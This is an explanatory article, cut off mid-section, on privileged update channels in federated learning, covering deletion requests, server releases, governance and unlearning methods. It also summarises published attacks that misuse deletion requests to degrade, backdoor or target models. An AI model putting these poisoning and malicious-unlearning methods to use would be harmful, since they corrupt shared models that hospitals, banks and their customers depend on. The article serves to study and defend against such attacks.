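# Privileged update channels as an attack surface in collaborative model training

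## What does it mean for one party to change a jointly trained model alone?

In collaborative training, several parties, such as hospitals, companies or the owners of millions of phones, jointly train one machine-learning model. The best-known form is federated learning, in which each party keeps its own data and sends only model updates to a central server, which combines them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They wanted to train models on what people type and photograph without collecting it. In *Federated Learning in Practice*, Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) describe production systems at Google, Apple and Meta, and report that Google had trained and launched more than thirty language models for its phone keyboard this way.

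Most changes to a jointly trained model are averaged across the parties, which gives each party a small share of influence, but some changes bypass the averaging. A hospital can ask the server to remove its data from the model, the operator can repair a damaged model, the server distributes the current version, and somebody decides who may take part. These routes all exist for good reasons, but they also let one party alter the shared model without the others' agreement, and often without their knowledge.

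### One round of training

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides each round of federated training into five steps. First, the server selects some of the available participants (parties that contribute updates, often called "clients" in papers). A phone, for example, may qualify only while it is idle, charging and on wi-fi. The server then sends the selected participants the current model, which is a list of numbers called weights, and a program for training it. Each participant runs the program on its own data, which changes the weights slightly, and sends back the result. The server combines these results. Finally, it applies the combined result to the shared model, and the next round starts from there. A typical run on phones takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, with 50 to 5,000 devices in each.

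Aggregation is the rule by which the server combines the results. The most widely used rule, according to Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, is still the one that McMahan and colleagues proposed, a weighted average. Suppose that $K$ participants take part in round $t$, that participant $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples, and that $n$ is the total for all $K$. If $w_{t+1}^k$ stands for the weights that participant $k$ arrives at, the new shared model is

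$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k .$$

Influence is proportional to data, so a hospital with half the records has half the say. Because the fractions add up to one, the same rule has a second form that shows the influence more directly. Write $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$ for the change that participant $k$ proposes to the current model $w_t$. Then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k .$$

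When 100 participants hold equal amounts of data, each participant's proposed change is multiplied by 1/100. If a weight is 2.00, and one participant returns 3.00 while the other 99 return 2.00, the average is 2.01. A party that can write to the model directly can set the weight to 3.00. The update is then $w_{t+1} = w_t + \Delta$, where the party's change $\Delta$ is applied in full, without being averaged with anyone else's.

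The 1% limit applies to each round. If a participant returned 3.00 every time and nobody else moved the weight, it would close 1% of the remaining gap each round and about 63% of the original gap in 100 rounds. In practice, if the new value makes the model worse on the other participants' data, their training moves the weight back the other way. This can also gradually undo a direct write if training continues afterwards, but not a write made after the last round, just before the model is released to users.

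### What the ordinary safeguards protect

Plain averaging is weak protection against an attacker. Poisoning means corrupting a model through the data, updates or requests that feed its training. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes poisoning that degrades a model overall from poisoning that changes its output only on chosen inputs. The second kind includes backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when an input contains a chosen trigger. In the first published demonstration, which NIST dates to 2017, researchers put a small patch on some training images and gave those images a wrong label. The trained classifier then gave that label to any image with the patch. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model gives the wrong output the attacker intended. Backdoors are hard to notice because this rate can be high while accuracy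 on everything else looks normal. Broad damage usually shows up in standard accuracy figures.

Robust aggregation is the standard defense against participants who send poisoned updates. It replaces the plain mean with a rule that limits or discards outliers. In the example above, a single returned value of 102 would raise the mean to 3.00, but the median would stay at 2.00. Other rules drop the extreme values before averaging or cap the size of each update.

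These rules help less than their proofs suggest. The proofs rest on assumptions that real participants often break, such as that honest parties hold similar data. A hospital with unusual patients can therefore look much like an attacker. Avent and colleagues cite tests by Fang and others in which several robust rules did little against poisoned updates. They also cite Bhagoji and others, who found that attackers with 10% of the devices could plant a backdoor even with anomaly detectors running on the server. In 2025, NIST likewise concluded that motivated attackers can get past these filters by designing their updates to evade them. The ordinary route into the model is therefore imperfectly protected, but an attacker still has to get around a filter.

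Secure aggregation, by contrast, is meant to protect participants from the server. An individual update can reveal what a person typed, but the server needs only the total. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) gives the example of text messages, where the protocol lets the server learn that one or more users wrote a certain word, but not which users. Participants hide their updates under random masks chosen to cancel in the sum. For example, if two participants share a secret random number, one can add it and the other subtract it. Each message then looks like noise, but the total is still correct. In the typical construction that *DisAgg* (2026) describes, participants first convert their updates to whole numbers modulo a large prime, which makes the cancellation exact and has almost no effect on accuracy.

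The two safeguards conflict, since it is hard to filter out an outlying update that secure aggregation has hidden. Neither offers much protection against a server that departs from the protocol, or against changes that never pass through aggregation. The server itself ordinarily runs robust aggregation. The common single-server form of secure aggregation, as Daly and colleagues explain, gives its guarantee against an "honest-but-curious" server, one that follows the protocol while trying to learn what it can from the messages it receives.

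### A few institutions or many devices

One participant's influence depends heavily on who is training. Avent and colleagues distinguish "cross-silo" training, typically among 2 to 100 organisations such as hospitals or banks, from "cross-device" training, which can involve up to ten billion phones and other devices. An attacker with one phone out of hundreds of millions may send at most one update in the whole run, while an attacker inside one of ten hospitals can take part in every round. The hospital's influence may also exceed its share of the data. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Badfu* that a specialist hospital can hold most of the examples of one disease, so an attacker who controls that hospital also controls how the model handles the disease.

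Institutions and phones also differ in how they can be identified. The server can address an institution by name, and the institution keeps records from one round to the next. Phones in a cross-device system have no such identifiers, and each round is assumed to use a fresh sample of them. This matters whenever the server has to verify who is making a request. It can at least look up whether a named hospital took part in training, but it is much harder to establish that a phone requesting a deletion is the one that contributed the data.

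### Four routes around the average

A privileged update channel is any route by which one party can change the shared model, or cause somebody else to change it, outside ordinary aggregation. The phrase is a descriptive label, not an established technical term. The definition includes indirect changes because some channels involve no access to the weights. For example, when a participant asks for a deletion, the server changes the model to carry out the request. Four kinds of channel account for most of the known problems.

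**Deletion requests** can come from participants or from the people whose data they hold, because consent can end after training has begun. European law recognises a "right to be forgotten". *Does 'federated unlearning' in AI improve data privacy* (Yazdinejad and Fitz-Gerald, 2026) notes similar rights of varying legal strength elsewhere, and gives the example of a hospital that wants an AI system to forget a patient. Erasing the patient's file from the hospital's disk does not change the model. The server has to change the model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on those data. Researchers call this unlearning, and they call the data to be removed the forget set.

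A deletion request skips the weighting applied to ordinary updates. One participant chooses what to leave out, and nobody else's data offsets that choice. This is true whether the server retrains from scratch through ordinary rounds or directly applies a correction, using an approximation that needs less computation. Robust aggregation rules help little here because they check updates, not requests. Yazdinejad and Fitz-Gerald find few safeguards that check whether a request is legitimate. In the test setup of *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* (2026), for example, the server does not verify who owns the records, where a message came from, or whether it has already processed the same submission. The protocol guarantees a result identical to retraining only if each deletion concerns data that the requester contributed and the system still retains.

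The server's operator controls the channel for emergency repairs and patches. If the operator discovers that some participants have been poisoning the model, they could retrain it, but that may take days, and people would be using a damaged model in the meantime. The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) describes rollback and subtraction methods for removing malicious participants, including one called FAST that works at the server, which shortens the period of exposure.

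In *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026), the server computes a correction to the poisoned model without the honest participants. It stores past updates and, once it has identified the malicious participants, averages their recent updates to estimate the direction in which they pushed the model. It then refines the estimate with a small clean dataset of its own and subtracts the result. This correction bypasses the average and any filter on it, so if the operator has accused the wrong participants, an honest mistake reaches the shared model at full strength, just as an attack would. The method also requires the server to read and store individual updates. McMahan and colleagues had seen no reason to store updates after applying them, and secure aggregation prevents the server from reading them individually. An operator who wants this kind of repair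 available later therefore has to give up that privacy safeguard beforehand.

**The server's release of the model.** The server releases a model to participants at the start of every round, and the operator releases the finished version to users. The release each round is necessary because participants need a common starting point. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit-recognition models gave a better model than either if both had started from the same weights, but a far worse one if they had started from different random weights. The channel belongs to anyone who has full control of the server, "either by design or by compromising the device", as Avent and colleagues put it.

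This channel can bypass every safeguard described so far, since the party that computes the average can release something other than that average. *PRoVeFL* (2026) notes that a malicious server can drop updates, alter them, or send incorrect global models back to participants. *No More Guessing* (2026) assumes that participants trust the server and load the weights it sends without verification, which seems to match ordinary practice. McMahan and colleagues conceded at the outset that the server requires some trust, and eight years later Daly and colleagues still saw little in current systems that would let an outsider verify what the server computes.

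Avent and colleagues describe several checks on releasing a model to users: manual quality assurance, live comparison with the previous model, and a staged rollout that lets the operator withdraw a bad version before it affects too many people. These catch accidents and would probably catch crude sabotage, but they are less likely to catch a backdoor, which stays inactive until its trigger appears. The application's owner sets the launch process, so the checks do not constrain an owner who also runs the server.

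**Governance authority over a run.** Before the averaging formula can be applied, someone must decide which model to train, which algorithm to use, whose updates to include and whose software to run. Governance authority is the power to make these decisions, and it may lie with a company, a founder, a group of key holders or an infrastructure operator. It exists even without a central server. In fully decentralised training, participants exchange results with their neighbours, but Avent and colleagues observe that somebody must still choose the model and its settings and work out what went wrong when training fails.

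*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the training of a 72-billion-parameter language model over the internet by participants who needed no permission to join. In each round, a component called a validator measures how much each participant's update reduces the model's error on small batches of data, combines this with other checks, and selects which updates to include in the average. This is a safeguard against bad updates, but it also concentrates power in whoever runs the validator or can rewrite its rules. No aggregation rule can guard against that party's choices, because the rule only combines the updates that have already been selected.

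Participants can publicly disagree about who really holds such authority. When the developer Covenant AI left the blockchain network Bittensor in April 2026, it alleged that the co-founder Jacob Steeves still controlled the network, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Steeves denied having the power to suspend payments to parts of the network, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*.

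### Impostors and legitimate holders

Any of these channels can fail in two ways, which need largely different remedies. An impostor can use a channel that belongs to someone else, for instance by sending a deletion request in a hospital's name or by breaking into the server, or a legitimate holder can misuse its own channel. *CARVY-FL* (2026) makes a related distinction for ordinary updates, between fake participants that an attacker adds and genuine ones that an attacker takes over. A takeover somewhat blurs the line between impostor and legitimate holder, because an intruder with a hospital's credentials is an impostor whose messages to the server look exactly like the hospital's.

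Identity checks stop impostors, unless a key has been stolen, but they don't stop a legitimate participant from misusing its access. Lu and colleagues describe a participant that asks the server to delete data it did contribute. The request follows the protocol, so the server has no forgery to detect, yet the deletion leaves a backdoor in the model. *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* reaches a similar conclusion about privacy, in a setting where a malicious participant tries to learn what others have deleted. It notes that ownership checks stop fabricated submissions and unauthorised replay of old ones, but that a participant can still learn from valid submissions. The countermeasures it names for this problem don't involve identity, and include releasing the model less often, answering requests in batches and adding noise.

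The server role and governance authority pose an additional difficulty because whoever legitimately holds them is usually the party that would carry out the checks. A server can verify every participant's credentials perfectly without giving the participants any reason to believe that its own release is the true average. For that, they need evidence they can examine themselves, or a rule that prevents any single party from making the decision alone.

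### The tools for checking

Proposals for securing these channels draw on a small set of cryptographic and hardware tools.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. If the function is secure, nobody can feasibly construct two different files with the same hash. Participants can therefore compare the hashes of the models they received to check whether the server sent everyone the same file, but not whether that file is correct.

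A commitment is a short published value that fixes data without revealing them. If its maker later discloses the data, anyone can check that they have not changed since the value was published. If participants committed to their training records before training, a later request to delete records that the commitment did not cover would stand out.

A digital signature ties a message to a secret key. Only the holder of the key can produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Signatures are the basic defence against impostors, but they do not show whether the signed request or patch is harmless. With threshold approval, a change takes effect only when a set number of key holders have signed it, so one stolen key or dishonest holder is not enough.

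A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct and reveals nothing else about its inputs. A server could in principle use one to prove that it had averaged the updates properly without disclosing any of them. Avent and colleagues report proofs of a few hundred bytes that take milliseconds to check, but producing one can require much more work than the computation itself. Checking the server is also difficult for a participant because the statement to verify involves other participants' hidden inputs.

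A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that keeps its contents secret even from the machine's administrator and can attest to a remote party which code it has loaded. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) combines these environments with open-source code so that outsiders can verify the privacy properties of the server's processing. Attestation identifies the program, but somebody still has to read it and decide whether it does what participants want. Avent and colleagues add that the hardware has difficulty excluding side channels, which are leaks through, for example, running time and memory access patterns.

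## How is a participant's data removed from a trained model?

### The legal duty

In Europe, the duty to delete comes from Article 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the GDPR. It lets people require a "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use their personal data, to erase those data "without undue delay". At least one of six grounds must apply, for example that the person has withdrawn consent and the controller has no other legal basis, or that the controller processed the data unlawfully. One of the article's five exceptions protects scientific research that erasure would seriously impair, and a group of hospitals training a diagnostic model might try to invoke it.

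Article 12(3) of the GDPR (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016) gives the controller one month after receiving a request to tell the person what it has done, with two further months if requests are complex or numerous. Read literally, this is a deadline for reporting back, but *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira et al., 2025) treats it as the deadline for the unlearning itself.

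The right to be forgotten, under Article 17 of the GDPR, belongs to individuals, who are not always the participants in training. Balordi, Stella and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem*, write that removing a participant's entire dataset corresponds most directly to this right. That fits when the participant is a person using their own phone. When the participant is a hospital, a patient's data is one record among thousands, and the patient has to ask the hospital, which must then get the shared model changed. A hospital that wants to leave the project has no Article 17 right of its own and would have to rely on its contract.

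### Do the weights count as personal data?

Regulators agree that the duty to erase personal data covers training datasets, but they have disagreed about whether it covers the model. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models store no personal data, so people's rights "cannot relate to the model itself", only to the inputs and outputs of a system built on it (Hamburg DPA, 2024). Later that year, the Irish regulator noted that the national authorities had no common view and asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which they coordinate, to provide one.

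Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), regulators must judge case by case whether a model is anonymous, because training can leave personal data "absorbed" in the weights. A model qualifies only if the likelihood of anyone extracting personal data from it, or obtaining them through queries, is insignificant, taking into account all the means people are reasonably likely to use. If a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed data, a regulator may order the developer to erase the data or, where proportionate, the model.

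This settles how to decide, but the answer is still open for most models. Unlike Hamburg's regulator, Germany's federal regulator, BfDI (2025), starts from the premise that AI models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (European Union, 2025) advises against assuming that either the updates or the finished model is anonymous.

In July 2026 the EDPB published draft guidelines on anonymisation in general. The Icelandic Data Protection Authority's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026) describes the test as whether somebody can single out a record, link it to other data or infer something about an individual. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the answer can differ between holders of the same data. If regulators extend this reasoning to weights,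 a model could be personal data for a server that has kept every participant's updates but anonymous for a user who has only the model.

The most practical guidance is *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) from the French regulator, CNIL. It applies the right to erasure to any model that is not anonymous, but allows the cost of retraining to be weighed against that right. A public figure who asks a language model's developer for erasure can in principle expect a refusal because retraining is so expensive, but a customer who finds that an insurer's model reveals the settlement of their claim can expect the insurer to propose a solution. CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy. If retraining is disproportionate, it recommends filters that stop the system outputting the data, provided users cannot circumvent them. That condition is hard to meet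 in federated learning, where every participant receives the weights and can run the model without the operator's filter.

### A case in which deletion is exact

Suppose that five participants hold the values 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and that the "model" they train is just the mean, which is 3. When the fifth participant leaves, the server multiplies the mean by five to recover the total, subtracts the 7 and divides by four:

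$$\frac{5 \times 3 - 7}{4} = 2 .$$

The other four would have got the same answer on their own. The server needs only the old mean, the number of participants and the departing value, so nobody else has to do anything. A few simple models allow the same kind of removal because their training uses the data only through sums. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression, is one of them, so a deletion protocol for it can guarantee the same result as retraining.

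Neural networks don't work this way, because they train over many rounds and each round starts from the result of the last. Suppose the same five participants start with a shared value of 0, and each moves it halfway towards its own value in every round. In the first round, four participants return 1 and the fifth returns 3.5, so the average is 1.5. In the second round, they start from 1.5. The four return 1.75 and the fifth returns 4.25, so the average is 2.25. Without the fifth participant, the averages would have been 1 and then 1.5.

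The server could try to repair the model by removing the fifth participant's changes and averaging the rest over four. The others moved by 1 in the first round and by 0.25 in the second, so the repaired value is 1.25, short of 1.5. The four moved by only 0.25 in the second round because the fifth had already pulled the model most of the way to their value. Without the fifth, they would have started that round at 1 and moved by 0.5.

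After every round, the server sends the new model to every participant, so one participant's data influence all the updates that follow. *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) calls this "knowledge permeation". The run can seldom be replayed exactly. Balordi and colleagues point out that participants come and go during training, and that the server may lack storage for every past model or access to individual updates.

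### Retraining from scratch

The only general way to remove the data exactly is to discard the model and train again without the forget set. The remaining participants train the new model, and the server coordinates them as before. The server needs no archive of past updates, so this method is compatible with secure aggregation, but the participants must still have their data. The removal is exact in the sense that the deleted data plays no part in the new training run. Training involves chance, so the new weights won't be identical to some ideal set.

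Retraining requires a whole new run, potentially thousands of rounds, for each batch of requests. CNIL accepts batching and suggests filters as a stopgap if the next retraining falls outside the legal time limit. When the participants are phones, many of the original devices will have left, so a retrained model would also lose the contributions of people who never asked for their data to be removed.

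Most research therefore tries to approximate retraining by starting from the existing model. *f-fum* (Karimian, Bagheri and colleagues, 2026) defines the aim as follows. Let $S$ be all the training data, $S_F$ the forget set and $S_R$ the rest. Training on everything gives the current model $\theta_0 = \mathcal{A}(S)$, and retraining would give $\theta_R = \mathcal{A}(S_R)$. An unlearning method $\mathcal{U}$ turns $\theta_0$ into $\theta_U = \mathcal{U}(\theta_0, S_F)$, and succeeds if the predictions of $\theta_U$ differ from those of $\theta_R$ by no more than some small amount. However, finding $\theta_R$ requires the retraining that the method is supposed to avoid.

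### Replaying or subtracting stored updates

FedEraser, a method from 2021, shortens the retraining by reusing its history. During the original training the server stores each participant's updates at regular intervals. When a deletion request arrives, it returns to the starting model and works through the stored rounds without the departing participant. In each one, the remaining participants train briefly from the corrected model to find out which direction their updates should now take. The server keeps the length of the old update and gives it the new direction. If $U$ is a participant's stored update and $V$ its new short one, the corrected update is

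$$\tilde{U} = \lVert U \rVert \, \frac{V}{\lVert V \rVert} .$$

FedEraser takes less computation than retraining because its local training is brief and it skips rounds. No theorem bounds how far its result can be from a retrained model, and the example above shows one source of error. When the model is a single number, an update's direction is only a plus or minus sign, so FedEraser would reuse the old lengths 1 and 0.25 and arrive at 1.25, as the simple repair did.

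Another early approach, from 2022, runs entirely on the server. No participant has to be online, which helps when devices have disappeared. The server subtracts all of the departing participant's past updates from the final model, which usually damages the model badly. It then repairs the damage by distillation, a technique in which one model (the "student") learns to imitate the outputs of another (the "teacher"). The teacher is the old model, and the server needs some unlabelled data on which to compare the two. But the teacher learned from the data that the server is trying to remove. Balordi and colleagues warn that students often inherit the teacher's traces of who was in the training set, so a model can pass one audit and still retain the information. The method also has no formal guarantee.

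Both methods need an archive of individual updates, and since no one can predict who will ask to leave, the server has to keep everyone's. For a model of 100 million weights at four bytes each, ten hospitals and 100 stored rounds come to 400 gigabytes. With millions of phones, the archive becomes unmanageable. The server also couldn't use secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from it. The European Union's advice on federated learning implies that stored updates may be personal data, in which case the duty to delete would cover the archive too.

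### Estimating a record's influence

Influence-based methods try to calculate how the trained model would shift if the forget set had been absent, without replaying anything. Let $J_F(\theta)$ be the total error of model $\theta$ on the forget set and $J_R(\theta)$ its total error on everything else. Training ends, ideally, at a point $\hat\theta$ where the combined error is lowest, so the two slopes cancel: $\nabla J_R(\hat\theta) = -\nabla J_F(\hat\theta)$. Once the forget set is gone, only $J_R$ matters, and $\hat\theta$ is no longer its lowest point. One step of Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the error to estimate where the lowest point lies, gives

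$$\theta' = \hat\theta + H_R^{-1} \, \nabla J_F(\hat\theta),$$

where $H_R$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of $J_R$. The simple mean is a convenient check. Take half the squared distance from each value as the error. At the mean of 3, the slope for the departing value is $3 - 7 = -4$, the curvature for the remaining four is 4, and the formula gives $3 - 4/4 = 2$, the correct answer.

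The formula is exact there because the error is a perfect parabola. A neural network's error is not, training often stops short of a minimum, and the Hessian of a model with a million weights has a trillion entries. Practical versions therefore approximate heavily. FedU, published in 2024, has the departing user's own device estimate the influence of that user's data. The server then doesn't need an archive, but it depends on the user requesting removal to supply the correction. Any assurance depends on the approximation being accurate, which is more plausible when the forget set is a small part of the data.

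Balordi and colleagues use curvature more cautiously. Participants send only the diagonal of the Hessian, one number per weight, computed on the finished model. The server uses these numbers to estimate which weights are most informative about the forget set, resets those weights, and lets the remaining participants train briefly to recover accuracy. On benchmark datasets, attacks that then tried to tell whether a record had been in the training set did little better than guessing. Accuracy, normalised against retrained models, was about 0.8, which looks like a substantial loss for many uses. The theory also assumes that training is deterministic, which is rarely true of federated training.

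### Noise in exchange for a guarantee

Unlike the previous approximations, SIFU (Sequential Informed Federated Unlearning) gives a mathematical bound on how much of a participant's influence remains. During training, the server saves each successive shared model and keeps a running score for each participant that bounds how much that participant can have changed the model so far. When a participant asks to leave, the server returns to the latest saved model at which their score was still below a set limit. It adds enough random noise to mask the remaining influence, then resumes training with the other participants.

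The guarantee borrows its form from differential privacy, a standard way of bounding what an output reveals about any one contributor. Let $M$ be the noisy model and $M'$ the one that the server would have obtained, with the same noise, had the participant never taken part. Then for every set $A$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M \in A] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M' \in A] + \delta ,$$

and the same holds with $M$ and $M'$ exchanged. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, no outcome is more than about 10.5% likelier than it would have been without the participant, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. Further training by the others doesn't weaken this, because it uses none of the deleted data.

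A stricter guarantee requires more noise or a return to an earlier model, and either means more retraining. In the worst case, the server restarts from the initial model. The bound also depends on assumptions about the error function that are hard to confirm for a large neural network. SIFU avoids FedEraser's archive of everyone's updates, but the server still needs access to each participant's contribution to score it.

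### Training in reverse

Gradient ascent changes the weights to increase the error on a participant's data, whereas ordinary training reduces it. In the version that Halimi and others proposed, which Karimian and colleagues use as a baseline, the departing participant runs gradient ascent on its own device, within a limit on how far the weights may change. The remaining participants then train for a few rounds to repair the side effects. The server needs no history of updates and no access to the data, but the departing participant has to cooperate and computes the correction itself.

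Removal is better measured by whether an attacker can distinguish deleted records from records that were never used. With equal numbers of each, a success rate of 50% is no better than guessing. A high error on the forget set is the wrong target, because a model that has never seen a patient's scan may still classify it correctly after learning from similar scans. Conspicuously poor performance on that scan reveals that it was deleted. Balordi and colleagues add that forcing a model to mispredict doesn't guarantee that the memorised information has gone.

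Unrestrained ascent can also ruin the model. In a two-dimensional toy problem, Karimian and colleagues pushed a classifier away from a few mislabelled points and found that it began to misclassify the good data too, so recovering it amounted to retraining. In their method, f-FUM, participants alternate between two steps. They first push the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original model's, then pull its predictions on the retained data back towards the original model's and towards the correct labels. The server only averages the updates after each step, and the process ends with a few rounds of training on the retained data.

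f-FUM needed up to eight times fewer exchanges between server and participants than full retraining. That is not the same as eight times faster, since the count leaves out local computation and the volume of data sent. Changing the mathematical measure of distance between predictions helped in some settings and gave mixed results in others. Like its predecessors, the method relies on tests to show that the data have gone, where SIFU has a proof.

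### How much of this is in use?

The evidence for these methods comes mostly from simulations. Karimian and colleagues used a single computing cluster to simulate removing one participant out of five or ten, with small image datasets such as CIFAR-100. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks*, a survey from January 2026, still describes the field as in its early stages. A company that uses federated learning in its products may not be able to unlearn data this way. It is difficult to tell from the research literature whether any operator routinely uses one of the approximate methods.

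Organisations also struggle with ordinary deletion. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports the findings of 32 regulators, who received questionnaire responses from 764 organisations. The regulators rated compliance as "average". They found that some organisations had no written procedures, were unsure how to erase data from back-ups, or used ineffective anonymisation instead of deletion. An organisation that struggles to purge its back-ups seems unlikely to have a tested procedure for removing data from a neural network. By accepting filters, and refusals based on cost, CNIL also weakens the legal pressure to develop one, at least for very large models.

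### Why deletion is a privileged channel

A deletion request can arrive months after the last round, when the server's filters on ordinary updates have stopped running. The resulting change also reaches the model's users. Under CNIL's guidance, a developer who retrains a model to honour a request must give users the updated version, by contract if necessary, and should encourage them to delete older copies.

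The law also favours acting on requests. A controller has at most three months to respond, and CNIL allows it to ask for proof that the data belong to the requester only if it has reasonable doubts. The controller may refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, but a request to delete genuine data after withdrawing consent will usually be neither. The EDPB notes that a regulator can also order erasure without a request from the person concerned. These rules protect people from organisations that would rather keep their data, but they also create a legal risk for an operator who delays acting on a suspicious request, such as one that a participant may have designed to damage the model.

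The operator often has little information for checking a removal request. The server can't inspect the records in the request or compare them with what the participant used in training. If it used secure aggregation, it also had no access to the participant's individual updates.

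## How have deletion requests been turned against the model?

An attacker can misuse a deletion request by lying about the data, for example by sending the server altered images instead of the ones used in training. An attacker can also ask the server to delete records it did contribute, chosen so that removing them makes the model harmful. A server that checks requests against its training records may detect false data, but it will find nothing wrong with a request to delete genuine records.

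Most of the experiments concern centralised systems, where one company trains a model on data that users upload. Two 2025 studies, FedMUA and BadFU, extended the attacks to federated learning.

### Requests that misstate the data

Unlearning methods usually assume that the forget set is part of the training data, so a false deletion request can distort the result. If a server holds the mean of five participants' values, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, it can remove the 7 exactly by calculating $(15 - 7)/4 = 2$. But if the departing participant claims that its value was 11, the server subtracts more than the participant contributed and gets $(15 - 11)/4 = 1$, which is lower than any participant's value.

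Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?*, named this problem over-unlearning and studied it in a cloud service that runs a model for a developer. The service has a test set but, perhaps for privacy reasons, no training data. Users who want their images deleted must therefore upload them again, and the service has no originals to compare them with. The attacker uploads slightly altered copies that look the same to a person but carry more information about the class than the originals.

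The damage varied widely. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, the model initially classified 79.8% of test images correctly. An honest request to delete 2,000 aeroplane images reduced this to 78.7%, while an altered request of the same size reduced it to 66.4%. Most of the loss was on aeroplanes, and the model then recognised only about 2% of them. The attacker could also influence which mistakes the model made. The model had originally recognised 878 test aeroplanes. It labelled 5 of these as cats after the honest request and 378 after a request designed to cause that error.

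On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the altered requests lowered overall accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points more than honest ones did. Hu and colleagues assumed that the attacker had contributed up to half of a class, and their models were already weak, with test accuracies between 51% and 80%. The study showed that a service could remove too much without noticing, but it did not show how much harm a small contributor could do to a good model.

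In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported far more severe effects from much smaller requests. They attacked gradient ascent, which increases the model's error on the forget set, and two variants with added terms to protect the rest of the model. Each request contained 10 to 100 images resembling genuine training images. When the attacker had full access to the model's weights, test accuracy fell to 3.6% on CIFAR-10, below the 10% expected from random guessing, and to 0.4% on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. The protective terms hardly helped, since the worst requests still lowered both variants' accuracy on the retained data by at least 89 percentage points.

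These figures are for the most damaging of several requests, after a search over attack settings. For CIFAR-10, the average request was almost as damaging, lowering test accuracy by about 80 points. For ImageNet, requests with ten images lowered accuracy by 35 points on average, with a standard deviation just as large, so some ruined the model and others had little effect.

An attacker who could only query the model for its errors was less successful. In the detailed results for CIFAR-10, this attacker reduced test accuracy by at most 38 points, which conflicts with the paper's abstract, where accuracy after such an attack is 8.5%. On ImageNet, the same attacker could still reduce accuracy by more than 80 points, but the losses again varied widely.

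A customer of a commercial service would rarely have full access to the weights, but in federated learning the server sends them to every participant, so the stronger attacker is more relevant to collaborative training. However, this attacker also measured the damage on the retained data, most of which belongs to other people and would be unavailable to a federated participant. The results also concern only one family of unlearning methods. Gradient ascent can ruin a model without an attacker if nothing restrains it, so part of the weakness probably lies in the method itself.

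### A targeted attack in federated learning

*FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends the false request to a federated setting and targets individuals. For example, several banks jointly train a credit-rating model, and one wants it to give a rival's customer a low rating. The malicious bank asks for the removal of information from a few of its own records, but its request overstates what should be removed. The server complies and also removes information that the model needs to judge the targeted customer correctly. The attack uses no trigger and succeeds if the model misclassifies the chosen record.

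The paper's main result is an 80% success rate when malicious requests cover only 0.3% of the training data. The experiments simulated 10 or 20 participants, two of them malicious, on a single workstation. The success rate averaged about 89% across three datasets when all participants held similar data, and about 68% when their data differed, which is more realistic for banks or hospitals. Ordinary deletion caused the model to misclassify at most 15% of the same targets. Overall accuracy barely changed, so an operator who checked only that figure would probably miss the attack.

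Robust aggregation did little to prevent the attack. On CIFAR-10, with similar data and FedEraser as the unlearning method, the attack succeeded on 95% of targets under plain averaging and 85% under the median. Each figure rests on only 40 targets, so the ten-point difference may be chance. Having more participants did weaken the attack, because the two attackers had a smaller share of the influence. A single attacker among 20 participants succeeded on more than 60% of targets in CIFAR-10 but on only 10% in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

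Chen and colleagues also tested the attack on real credit records, the data closest to their example. It succeeded on 50% to 60% of targets, but the model classified only about 55% of customers correctly. A bank would be unlikely to rely on such a model, so this experiment is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a good one.

### Truthful requests that make deletion expensive

An attacker can sometimes damage a model just by choosing which genuine training images to have deleted. Huang and colleagues considered a service that keeps out altered images by storing all its training images, matching every request to the closest originals and deleting only those. They drew 3,000 random sets of ten genuine CIFAR-10 images and removed each set by gradient ascent. The worst set left the model with an error of 30.9% on the retained data, compared with 3.8% for a normal set.

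In the earliest of these attacks, first released in 2021, the aim was to waste the operator's computing time. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, studied a method for linear models that normally answers each deletion request with a fast, approximate correction. Random noise added during training hides the small errors that these corrections leave behind. The server keeps a running upper bound, $\beta$, on the total error, and retrains from scratch when the noise can no longer hide it. After each deletion the bound grows as follows:

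$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \gamma \,\lVert X \rVert \, \lVert \Delta\theta \rVert \, \lVert X \Delta\theta \rVert .$$

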